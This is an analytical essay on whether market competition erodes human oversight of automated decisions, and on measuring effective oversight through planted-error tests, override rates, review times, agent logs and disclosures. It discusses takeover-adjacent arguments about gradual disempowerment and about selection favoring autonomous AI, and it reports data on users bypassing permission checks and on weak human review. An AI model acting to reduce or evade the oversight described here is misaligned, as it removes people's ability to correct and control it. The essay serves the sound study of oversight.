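# Does automation help organizations survive? How to test whether competition removes human oversight

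## The claim that competition removes human oversight, and what would test it

Organizations that hand decisions to software usually keep some human oversight, meaning that people check the automated decisions and have the power to change or stop them. For example, a loan officer can reverse an automated refusal, and an engineer can halt a program that is changing live systems. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect competition to eliminate this oversight. They argue that checking takes time and money, so firms that insist on it will lose to firms that do not. Unlike most claims about AI risk, this one concerns firms, whose closures, sales and market shares economists have recorded for decades.

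The claim that competition removes human oversight has two main sources. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could gradually lose influence over society, without any AI system trying to seize power, as machines become the more competitive choice in almost every role. By this argument, companies with strict human oversight become uncompetitive against those willing to cede control. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, borrows from evolutionary biology the argument that selection operates wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI development to meet all three conditions and to favor systems that act with little human intervention. In a hypothetical scenario from the paper, overseers check the machine's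 work carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency", and companies that resist "will simply be outcompeted".

Kulveit and colleagues write about competition among firms, while Hendrycks writes mostly about competition among AI systems, which could spread through an industry without any company closing. Data on firms are therefore direct evidence on the first argument but only partial evidence on the second.

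Neither argument includes an estimate of how strong the competitive pressure is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay criticizing the first argument, objects that the outcome depends on how strong that pressure is relative to people's self-interested reasons for keeping control. The large-scale data on disempowerment concern individuals, so they don't measure whether a firm with fewer reviewers outlasts its rivals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases of each kind in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

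### The links in the claim

The claim is a chain of four statements, and researchers can test each one separately:

1. Oversight costs money or time.
2. The cost lowers a firm's profit or growth.
3. Lower profit leads to closure or lost market share.
4. Firms with less oversight take the losers' place.

How much time and labor oversight takes depends on its form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. Approving each decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and reviewers start rubber-stamping when volume is heavy. Reviewing aggregate results is easy to scale but reveals harm to individuals late.

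Even skeptics of the general claim that competition removes human oversight accept it where a person must approve each decision. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect such approval either to become a formality or to lose out to a less safe approach. But they call it an extreme form of oversight and point to audits, monitoring and automatic circuit breakers as alternatives. If they are right, the failure of firms that approve every decision by hand would be little evidence about firms that oversee machines in other ways. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are less hopeful about the cost of oversight. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep pushing down the cost of automating a task, while limited human time constrains how far the cost of verifying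 the result can fall.

A cost lowers profit only if nothing offsets it. Take an invented lender whose software decides 100,000 applications a year. Reviewing each takes six minutes of a $40-an-hour employee's time, or $4 a decision and $400,000 a year. If the software errs in 2% of cases and reviewers correct 60% of the errors, they put right 1,200 decisions. Review pays for itself if an uncorrected error costs the lender more than about $333. In general it pays when

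*e* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *e* is the machine's error rate, *q* is effective oversight (the share of machine errors that human review in fact corrects), *L* is the firm's loss from an error left standing, and *c* is the cost of reviewing one decision. The formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct decision, which is generous to them.

*L* counts only what the firm itself loses. Catalini and colleagues expect it to become rational for firms to deploy unverified systems, because the firms keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. Liability law can raise *L*. A law could instead make every competitor pay *c*, so that paying it puts no firm at a disadvantage.

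The strength of competitive pressure matters most in the step from profit to closure, and economists often find that market selection is weak. Suppose half the firms in an industry review strictly and half do not, and that strictness raises the yearly chance of closing from 5% to 5.5%. After ten years, with no new entrants, strict firms still make up almost 49% of the survivors. If strictness doubled the chance of closing to 10%, they would make up about 37%. Oversight is a competitive disadvantage in both cases, but only the larger effect would change the industry much within a decade.

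The claim needs separate evidence that less strict firms replace the strict ones that close. When a strict firm closes, its customers may go to another strict firm or to a newcomer that advertises its human reviewers. In either case, oversight across the industry would not necessarily fall.

### Automation and oversight are different variables

The automation degree of an organization is the share of its tasks or decisions that machines carry out. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats automation and human control as separate axes, so a high automation degree need not mean low oversight. An airbag combines high automation with low human control, a piano has low automation and high human control, and a mousetrap has little of either. Surgical robots have a good deal of both, since the machinery lets surgeons cut more precisely. An influential tradition instead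 equates high automation with low oversight. The ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, so human control falls as automation rises.

Firms can differ in the same way. An insurer might use software to settle 95% of claims, while a well-staffed team re-examines every large claim and a random tenth of the rest, and can shut the system off. A haulage company might automate only its fuel surcharges, perhaps 5% of its decisions, and never review them. In a dataset that records only the degree of automation, the insurer would appear to have gone further in removing people from control, even though only the insurer reviews its automated decisions.

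So a finding that heavily automated firms last longer would not show that oversight shortens a firm's life. Statements of the claim often fail to separate automation from the loss of oversight. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that those who refuse to rely on AI to guide decisions will be outpaced. That is a prediction about automation, and it could come true in an industry where every surviving firm reviews its machines as closely as the insurer does. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, similarly objects to proposed indicators on the grounds that people who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost any power that matters.

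Formal oversight is the review described in an organization's rules or reports, and it can exist where effective oversight, meaning review that corrects errors, is close to zero. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, stress that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and they collect evidence that long use of automated systems erodes the skills an overseer needs. The chain above concerns both kinds of oversight, because a firm pays for the review it formally carries out but benefits only from the errors that review corrects. Outsiders can rarely observe effective oversight.

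### What it means for an organization to survive

An organization survives a period if it is still operating as a separate organization under its own management when the period ends. It can fail to survive in several ways, which have different implications for the claim.

Bankruptcy, in which a firm cannot pay its debts, comes closest to what the claim predicts, though a court may let a bankrupt firm reorganize and keep operating. Acquisition ends a firm's independence, but buyers take over successful firms as well as struggling ones, and the reviewers may keep their jobs under the new owner. Voluntary closure covers solvent businesses whose owners retire or see a better use for their money. A study that treated all three outcomes as failure would count a start-up sold at a high price as a failed firm.

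The number of failures among self-driving car companies depends on how failure is defined. Cruise shut down and Uber sold its self-driving unit, and Narayanan and Kapoor connect both exits with poor safety. Both parent companies stayed in business, so a list of bankrupt corporations would include neither case. Firms can also lose most of their customers and stay open for years, so a test should measure market share as well as closure.

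### Market selection and adaptation

Competition could reduce oversight in two ways. In market selection, firms with some trait close or lose market share because of that trait. In adaptation, a surviving firm changes its own practices, for instance by copying a rival. Hendrycks's scenario includes both adaptation, when companies drop their checks, and selection, when companies that refuse go under.

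A fall in an industry's average oversight doesn't show whether firms cut their oversight or the firms with more oversight closed. Suppose ten insurers are the same size. Human reviewers correct 80% of the software's errors at five of them and 40% at the other five, so the average is 60%. Five years later, the average is 40%. The five stricter insurers may have looked at their rivals' costs and cut their review teams, with all ten still in business. Or the stricter five may have closed, and the others may have taken over their customers without changing their own oversight.

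To separate the routes, a researcher has to follow each firm. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis for applying natural selection outside biology, does the bookkeeping. In a form suited to market shares it reads

Δ*ō* = Cov(*w*, *o*) + E(*w* Δ*o*)

Here *ō* is the industry average, *o* is a firm's oversight at the start, Δ*o* is the change in that firm's own practice, and *w* is its final market share divided by its initial one. The covariance and the mean both weight firms by initial share. If the strict insurers cut their teams, every *w* equals 1, the covariance is zero, and the last term accounts for the whole 20-point fall. If they closed instead, *w* is 0 for them and 2 for the rest, and the covariance accounts for the whole fall. Even then, the covariance shows only that strict firms shrank, which may have had nothing to do with their strictness.

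Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, point out that companies constantly copy competitors, which makes markets a poor match for textbook natural selection. Copying also makes selection harder to detect, because once firms with strict oversight have imitated those with lax oversight, there is no difference left to compare. Firms may copy because they fear closure, so competition could remove oversight from an industry even if no firm in it failed.

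Some of the decline in human oversight might happen without competition. In Hendrycks's scenario, overseers stop checking after a long run without corrections, and the same could happen at a monopoly or a tax office. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts that organizations that make AI easier to deploy without setting firmer limits on its authority will see rates of human intervention fall, and it suggests measuring how often people override AI tools in software operations. A fall in the override rate, the share of reviewed machine decisions that a person changes, would not identify the cause, because the rate also drops when the machine gets better.

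### Four hypotheses

**Oversight is a handicap.** The claim that competition removes human oversight holds when review costs a firm more than the errors it prevents would, and the difference is large enough to affect whether the firm closes or grows.

**Oversight protects firms.** Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will push firms to control their AI, since poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, known for its caution, pulled ahead of Cruise and Uber. They think safety caused the difference. Cruise's loss of its license supports them, but it also means that a regulator did part of the selecting, and a handful of companies is a small sample. They offer social media as a counterexample, because harm there is hard to trace to a product. Boudry and Friederich add aviation, where airlines compete on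 safety and where security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Neither the self-driving car example nor the aviation example isolates the effect of human review of automated decisions. Catalini and colleagues fear unverified deployment, yet they call verification an increasingly defensible asset for a company.

Oversight may make no difference to an organization's survival. Review may cost too little to matter, customers may be slow to switch to competitors, or the gains and losses from oversight may roughly cancel out.

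**The effect depends on how capable the AI is.** Better systems make fewer errors, so *e* falls. If the invented lender's software erred in 0.2% of cases instead of 2%, an uncorrected error would have to cost over $3,300 for review to pay for itself. Reviewers may also start to overturn correct decisions. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which draws on a forecasting tournament about new ventures, concludes that human oversight may worsen decisions once the machine outperforms people. *q* may fall as well. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a model of firms that automate under competitive pressure, cites research showing that effective oversight gets harder as AI improves. However, firms give capable systems larger tasks, which raises *L* and strengthens the case for review.

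| Hypothesis | Otherwise similar firms | A rule forces more oversight on some firms but not their rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Handicap | Firms with more oversight close more often or lose share | The affected firms lose share |
| Protection | Firms with more oversight close less often, above all after costly machine errors | The affected firms hold or gain share, perhaps after an expensive start |
| No difference | Closure and growth are nearly equal | Shares barely move |
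| Depends on capability | The direction of the gap changes with the quality of the AI | The affected firms gain where the AI errs often and lose where it outperforms its reviewers |

A firm without human reviewers saves money every month, but the serious failures that reviewers would have prevented may happen only once in ten years. A three-year study could therefore find that reviewers handicap firms, when a fifteen-year study of the same firms would find that reviewers protect them.

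The clearest evidence against the claim would come from firms that face strong competition and use similar AI but differ in how effectively people oversee it. The claim would fail for that industry and that generation of AI if the firms with more effective oversight lasted as long and grew as fast as the others, and if the estimate were precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to reshape the industry. It would also count against the claim if sheltered organizations, such as public agencies and local monopolies, dropped oversight as quickly as firms with many rivals, because competition would then be an unlikely cause. Defenders of the claim can always reply that AI is not yet capable enough for oversight to be a handicap. To make that reply testable, they would have to name the level of capability, and the tasks, at which they expect oversight to become one.

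Self-selection and survivorship bias can distort any such comparison. Self-selection means that firms that choose to automate already differ from those that do not. Good management, for example, might explain both why a firm automated early and why it survived. Survivorship bias comes from studying only firms that still exist. A survey of today's lenders leaves out every lender that closed, including any that closed because nobody was checking the software.

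## Measuring how much oversight an organization exercises

A researcher comparing strict firms with lax ones needs a numerical measure of each firm's oversight, and the easiest measures to collect describe formal oversight. For example, a lender's rulebook may state that an employee approves every automated refusal. But often nobody, including the lender's managers, knows whether that employee would catch a wrong refusal.

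Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They say an overseer needs both the understanding to recognize a problem and the control to act on it. Poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" and warn that a company can keep its reviewers but deny them the time, evidence or authority to challenge the machine.

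### A formula for effective oversight

Before human review can correct a machine error, the case has to reach a reviewer, the reviewer has to notice the error, and the organization has to uphold the objection. Effective oversight, *q*, is therefore a product:

*q* = *r* × *n* × *u*

Here *r* is the share of the machine's errors that fall in reviewed cases, *n* is the chance that the reviewer notices such an error, and *u* is the chance that the reviewer's objection then prevails. The formula doesn't assume that these steps are independent, because *n* covers only errors in reviewed cases and *u* covers only errors the reviewer noticed.

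Suppose a firm reviews every decision, but its hurried reviewers notice only 10% of the errors and their managers uphold half of the objections. The firm corrects 1 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 5% of its errors. A rival sends only suspicious cases to people. Those cases contain 60% of the errors, the reviewers notice 70% of them, and managers uphold 90% of the objections, so the rival corrects 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 37.8%. A survey that measured the share of decisions people review would rank the first firm higher, even though the rival corrects more than seven times the share of errors.

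The costs differ too. The invented lender from the previous section handles 100,000 applications a year, with 2,000 machine errors and reviews that cost $4 each. If it reviewed every application in the hurried way, it would spend $400,000 to correct 100 errors, or $4,000 an error. Suppose instead that it reviewed only suspicious cases, which made up 15% of applications. Even if each review took three times as long, the lender would spend $180,000 to correct 756 errors, or about $238 an error. If a study finds that firms with more review close more often, the reason might therefore be only that badly run review is expensive.

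The number of cases people need to review also depends on the AI system. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, which are questions about a patient's record, such as whether a kidney injury followed a CT scan. An oversight rule determined which answers to accept and which to pass to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. A hospital using Sonnet 5 could therefore review about a quarter fewer cases than one using GPT-5.4 and be just as reliable. The framework treats reviewers' performance as an input, so the result reflects how well cases are selected for review and doesn't measure how vigilant the reviewers are.

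The formula gives a $10 error the same weight as a fatal one, and it doesn't count correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones. It also leaves out oversight of the system as a whole. Gaube and colleagues describe a layer of oversight in which developers track accuracy over many cases and retrain the model when it declines. This lowers the machine's error rate, *e*, but leaves *q* unchanged, so a firm that relies mainly on this kind of oversight would score close to zero.

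### Surveys of executives and records of staffing

Researchers can survey thousands of firms and ask directly about oversight, which few other business data measure. Economists have built an index of AI use from US Census data, but it measures automation rather than oversight. However, executives who answer a survey can usually report only their firm's policy, and practice may have drifted from it.

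Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, long asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that a computer carries out directly. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. An executive whose engineers used the tool could have sincerely but wrongly answered that a person approves every command.

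Surveys could measure oversight better with more specific questions. A firm that reviews one decision in a hundred can answer yes to "Does a person review automated decisions?" Researchers could instead ask how many machine decisions reviewers changed last month, and whether a reviewer needs a manager's permission to change one. They could also put these questions to the reviewers themselves.

Staffing records cover even more firms, since governments collect them for tax and statistics. But there is good reason not to use the span of control, the number of employees per manager, as a stand-in for oversight. *The Employment Consequences of Robots*, a study of Canadian businesses between 2000 and 2015, found that firms that invested in robots employed more people in total but fewer managers, and that the remaining managers had wider spans. The study's explanation is that robots make production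 more consistent, so managers have less need to monitor workers.

If that is right, the span of control measures how closely a firm supervises people, so it could widen even at a factory that checks its robots more carefully than before. The people doing the checking may not be managers. Robot investment coincided with more high-skilled employees, and authority over decisions moved away from managers, sometimes up the hierarchy and sometimes down. A count of managers would miss a technician who can stop the production line. Counting the employees whose job is to review machine decisions would be more useful, although job titles rarely identify them.

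### Company disclosures and platform records

Some companies publish the share of their decisions they have fully automated. Upstart, whose AI models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, put its share of fully automated loans at 91% in its annual report for 2024, up from 87% in 2023. In its results for 2025, Upstart (2026) reported more than 90%.

The two reports use different definitions of full automation. For 2024, a car loan counted as fully automated if Upstart required no human involvement up to the signing of the loan agreement. For car loans and home equity credit lines, the later definition covers only the steps up to loan approval, because local requirements and outside parties can make human action necessary before funding. Both definitions cover only human involvement that Upstart itself requires, so a bank employee who studied an application would not change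 the percentage. Both percentages are shares of loans made, so they leave out refused applications. People still influence refusals, because each bank sets its own minimum credit score and other hard limits, which account for most denials.

Subtracting Upstart's 91% automation rate from 100% therefore doesn't measure oversight. The result leaves out the banks' own checks and limits, and it counts a loan as overseen even if an employee only chased a missing document.

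The insurer Lemonade reported that at the end of 2025 a bot took the first notice of a loss 96% of the time, and that the company had automated roughly 55% of its claims. The same claims department is therefore 96% or 55% automated, depending on the task. Human experts handle the claims that the bot isn't authorized to settle or in which it detects a concern, so the software helps to determine *r*. If the bot pays a bad claim without detecting anything odd, no expert sees it. The share of claims that reach experts therefore doesn't reveal the share of errors that reach them.

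Companies also tailor their disclosures to their audience. Upstart's chief executive told investors that the dollar value of loans grew 86% in 2025 while headcount grew 18%, "a ratio any business would die for." A company that promotes itself this way has little reason to say much about the checks that people still carry out.

Online platforms' records come closer to a common standard. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms, except small ones, to explain each decision to remove or restrict a user's content and to send the explanation to a public Transparency Database. Platforms also mark each decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. Few other sources record human involvement in individual decisions at competing companies.

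But the platforms fill in the form themselves. "Partially automated" covers both a moderator who studies a post for ten minutes and one who clicks through hundreds an hour. The field also does not record whether the moderator ever disagreed with the software. The database leaves out posts that the software wrongly left online, so researchers cannot use it to calculate what share of the software's errors a person had the chance to see.

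### Override rates and seconds per decision

The override rate looks like a direct measure of human influence, but it mixes the quality of the reviewers with the quality of the machine. Among reviewed decisions,

override rate = *e* × *n* × *u* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the machine's error rate in those decisions and *f* is the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. Suppose reviewers notice 70% of errors, win 90% of their objections and never change a correct decision. If the machine errs in 2% of cases, they override 1.26% of its decisions. A better model that errs in 0.5% of cases brings the override rate down to about 0.3%, though the reviewers are exactly as good as before. Inattentive reviewers who noticed only 17.5% of errors would produce the same 0.3% with the old model. And if good reviewers began to spoil 1% of correct decisions, their override rate would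 rise to 2.24%, which a careless analyst might take for stricter oversight.

The rate also depends on which decisions a researcher counts. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of its plans. Most requests concern harmless commands, so the 97% alone would not prove that users are inattentive. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. That assumption may explain why people read the plan closely and then approve the individual steps with little scrutiny.

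Very short review times are stronger evidence that people aren't checking decisions. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported on a system that the health insurer Cigna used to refuse payment. An algorithm flagged claims for tests and treatments that weren't on a list of acceptable ones for the patient's diagnosis. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and Cigna doctors signed the denials. According to company documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

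That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Six-minute reviews, like those at the invented lender, would have taken 30,000 hours. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that doctors had rejected claims without examining them.

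A very short review limits how high *n* can be, since nobody can assess a medical file in a second, but a long review doesn't guarantee a high *n*, because the reviewer may be looking at something else. Average review time can also hide the fact that a reviewer is focusing on the right cases. A reviewer who passes 95 cases at one second each and spends ten minutes on each of the other five averages only about 31 seconds per case.

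If a firm has no record of how long reviews take, reviewers' workloads give a rough upper limit on the time spent per decision. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if the doctor had spent eight hours every weekday reviewing only these claims, that would have allowed less than ten seconds per claim on average.

Appeals expose some of the errors that reviewers let through. One of the Cigna denials was for a $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal such denials. Unless wrongly refused patients appeal much more often than others, appeals miss most errors and reveal only those that affect unusually persistent people.

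### Logs of how people supervise AI agents

Companies that supply AI agents can log how customers supervise them, which shows what customers do rather than what their policies say. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. By that measure, experienced users exercise much less oversight. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users.

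Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. The logs are consistent with that, but they don't measure whether watching catches more errors than approving did. Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic had its model Claude sort a sample of interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they were reacting to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had received enough help to continue alone. Even at the start, people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from those who gave up after ten.

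Anthropic also studied the agents that other companies build on its models, using a sample of nearly a million individual actions. In 73% of actions, a person appeared to be in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones. Claude again did the classifying, using the context around each action, which did not include any later review in the customer's own systems. Because the sample consists of actions, it overrepresents agents that work in many small steps. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering.

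The main advantage of logs for research on firms is their scale. Another Anthropic study of Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from roughly 235,000 people. If a supplier grouped its sessions by employer and linked them to records of closures, researchers would have a behavioral measure of oversight for thousands of firms. But they would have to account for changes in the product. In August 2026, Anthropic began to make an automated check, rather than human approval, the default for many customers, so human approvals would have fallen even if no customer had reconsidered how much oversight it wanted.

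### Tests with planted errors

A planted-error test measures *n* directly. The experimenter slips a known error into the work a reviewer is checking, makes sure the error can do no harm, and records whether the reviewer objects. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

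Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Every request went to a person and every refusal was final, so *r* and *u* both equal 1. Effective oversight in this setting was therefore 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it cited the result in support of replacing manual approval with its own automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they worked in a practice environment and had less to lose than engineers on their employer's live systems. On the other hand, the commands were blatant, and subtler errors would be harder to notice.

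A firm that adopted the classifier would record less human oversight, because people would no longer check most commands, but it would stop more of the dangerous ones. A good dataset would therefore list automated checks separately from human review. Otherwise, firms that replaced weak human review with strong software checks would look the same as firms that stopped checking.

Inside a company, planted errors should resemble the machine's real mistakes and be about as rare, because reviewers who often find errors will look harder. If the tester follows each objection through to the final decision, the test also measures *u*, but it cannot measure *r* because the tester decides where to put the errors. To estimate *r*, experts must re-examine a random sample of all the firm's decisions, including those nobody reviewed. With an error rate of 2%, a sample of 5,000 decisions would contain about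 100 errors. If the firm's reviewers had seen 60 of them, *r* would be about 60%, give or take ten points.

### What a poor measure does to a survival study

Studies of firm survival usually estimate how a trait changes the natural logarithm of the hazard, which is the chance that a firm closes in a given period if it has lasted until then. Suppose that a standard increase in effective oversight really changes the log hazard by −0.20, which cuts the hazard by about 18%. But the researcher has only a survey score, and real differences in oversight account for 40% of its variation. The rest is noise from vague questions and mistaken answers.

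The estimated effect then shrinks to about 0.4 × −0.20 = −0.08, which looks like a cut of only 8% in the closure rate. Some firms score high only because they answered generously, and some that score low are stricter than they look. High and low scorers therefore differ less in real oversight than their scores suggest, so their closure rates also differ less.

The study also needs about 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as much data. With perfect measurement, roughly 196 closures would give it an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the conventional 5% significance level. With the survey score, it needs about 490. In a group of 1,000 firms where 50 close each year and new firms replace them, observing enough closures would take about ten years instead of about four. A researcher using the survey score who stopped after four years would more likely than not find no significant effect, and might wrongly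 conclude that oversight makes no difference.

A second variable can make matters worse. Suppose the researcher adds the automation degree to the analysis and measures it accurately. In this example automation has no effect of its own on survival, but heavily automated firms tend to have less effective oversight, with a correlation of −0.6. Because the survey score is noisy, a firm's automation degree contains extra information about its true oversight, and the statistical model puts that information to use. The estimates come out at roughly

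oversight: −0.20 × 0.30 = −0.06

automation: −0.20 × (−0.6) × 0.70 = +0.08

Among firms with the same automation degree, real differences in oversight account for 0.30 of the variation in the score, and noise accounts for the other 0.70. The real share is lower than 40% because comparing equally automated firms removes some of the real differences in oversight but none of the noise.

Automation has no effect in the example, yet it now appears to endanger firms and to matter more than oversight. Leaving out oversight, as most existing studies do, would raise the automation estimate to +0.12. If oversight hurt firms' survival, the estimates would all change sign, and automation would appear to prolong firms' lives when the real cause was the lack of reviewers.

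### When firms gain by reporting oversight

These calculations assume that measurement errors are random, but they are not when a firm gains by appearing to have more oversight than it does. A law may demand human review, or it may apply only to fully automated decisions, so a firm can escape it by adding a person to the process. In both cases an outsider can easily check that a person took part, but it is much harder to check whether that person would notice an error.

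The cheapest way to comply is therefore to have employees approve every decision with little review. The hypothetical lender could spend $400,000 a year on six-minute reviews or about $5,600 on five-second approvals. In both cases, its records would show that a named employee approved each decision.

Cigna saved money in a similar way. Former executives told ProPublica that having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before denying it could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. Having doctors sign denials in bulk removed most of that cost while keeping a doctor's name on the letter. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the bulk process, which it had been paying for without review, it estimated that the new denials would save $2.4 million a year.

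Firms with the least effective oversight have the most room to exaggerate it. Suppose one lender corrects 40% of its machines' errors and another corrects 5%. Once a rule requires human review, both report that people review every decision, so the difference of 35 percentage points doesn't appear in the data, however large the sample. The rule could also mislead researchers who compare firms before and after it takes effect. Reported oversight would jump while closures stayed level, and the researchers might conclude that oversight doesn't harm firms, when the firms had added almost none.

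An easy check is to compare what a company tells investors, who tend to reward automation, with what it tells regulators, who tend to reward human review. A firm warrants further investigation if it advertises decisions "without human intervention" to shareholders while assuring a regulator that a person examines each one.

### Which measure to use

The measures below are in order of validity, meaning how closely each tracks the share of machine errors that people correct. A coverage rank of 1 means the measure could realistically include the most firms.

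| Validity | Measure | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted errors, plus an audit of random decisions | 8 | Each firm has to agree |
| 2 | Logs of how people supervise AI agents | 3 | Later review is invisible, and product defaults change |
| 3 | Seconds per decision | 7 | Reveals very poor review but cannot confirm good review |
| 4 | Override rate | 6 | Falls when the machine improves |
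| 5 | "Automated decision" field in the EU database | 4 | Platforms classify their own decisions |
| 6 | Surveys of executives | 2 | Executives know the policy better than the practice |
| 7 | Company disclosures of automated decisions | 5 | Measure automation, with changing definitions |
| 8 | Staffing and span of control | 1 | Mostly reflect the supervision of workers |

The measures with the widest coverage are mostly among the least valid, so a large study would do best to combine a broad measure with a more valid one. It could survey several thousand firms and run planted-error tests at a few hundred of them, chosen at random. The tests would show how much of the variation in the survey score is real. If 40% were real, the researcher could divide the estimate of −0.08 by 0.4 to recover −0.20, although the margin of error would grow in the same proportion.

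Measuring one firm's catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 planted errors, but a comparison across many firms could use shorter tests because it can tolerate more noise in each firm's result. If catch rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each firm is tested with ten planted errors, about two-thirds of the variation in measured rates reflects real differences between firms. Refusals would be a bigger problem, because the firms with the weakest review have the most reason to refuse testing. A regulator with the power to inspect could test those firms too.

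## Surveys and histories of individual companies

The most common evidence on whether automation helps firms is surveys of operating companies and histories of individual ones. Both are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence of market selection because surveys leave out the firms that closed and histories cover only the few that became famous.

### Executive surveys of AI use

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. They ran the survey between November 2025 and January 2026 with the help of three central banks, whose involvement made executives more willing to answer. About 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of the executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had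 not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked more about money in a smaller American survey of 734 financial executives near the end of 2025. The median planned AI budget for 2026 was $300,000 among firms with at least 500 workers and $12,500 among smaller firms, which planned to spend it mostly on subscriptions, services and training. Reported changes in revenue and employment implied that AI had raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% in 2025, less than the productivity gain the executives themselves estimated. The researchers suggest that the revenue may not have arrived yet, but the gap is also a reason to be careful with executives' impressions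 of what AI has done for their firm.

Neither survey measures oversight. Baslandze and colleagues asked how AI had changed decisions but combined speed and accuracy in one item, so a lender that decided faster because it had stopped checking refusals could give the same answer as one whose decisions had become more accurate.

The surveys also leave out firms that had already closed. If 5% of firms close each year, then for every 6,000 that last three years, about 1,000 others close. By comparison, only about 650 of the firms in the four-country survey reported that AI had any effect on their productivity. If AI had ruined a few hundred companies, their executives would not have been surveyed, and the survey could still have found that AI made little difference.

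This omission matters less for the questions Yotzov and colleagues set out to answer. They show that sales and employment in the American and British panels have tracked national figures for a decade, so the panels seem to describe operating firms well. The omission becomes a problem when someone uses answers from operating firms to explain why firms survive.

### Survivorship bias

Take 100 firms that automate heavily and 100 that don't, all the same size at the start. Over five years, 30 of the automating firms close and the other 70 grow by 8%. Of the other 100 firms, 10 close and 90 grow by 4%. A researcher who surveys the survivors finds that automating firms grew twice as fast. Counting each closure as a loss of 100% reverses the result:

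automating firms: 0.70 × 8% + 0.30 × (−100%) = −24.4%

other firms: 0.90 × 4% + 0.10 × (−100%) = −6.4%

Counting the firms that closed, the automating group lost almost a quarter of its business, while the other group lost about a sixteenth. Studies that find faster growth among AI adopters but follow only the adopters that survived may therefore overstate that growth. Including the closures doesn't prove that automation caused them, since weaker firms may have automated in desperation.

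The bias can also hide the harm a practice does to firms. If the cost of human review drove the weaker strict firms out of business, the strict firms still operating would be unusually well run. They might grow as fast as their lax rivals, and a survey would not show that review had been a handicap.

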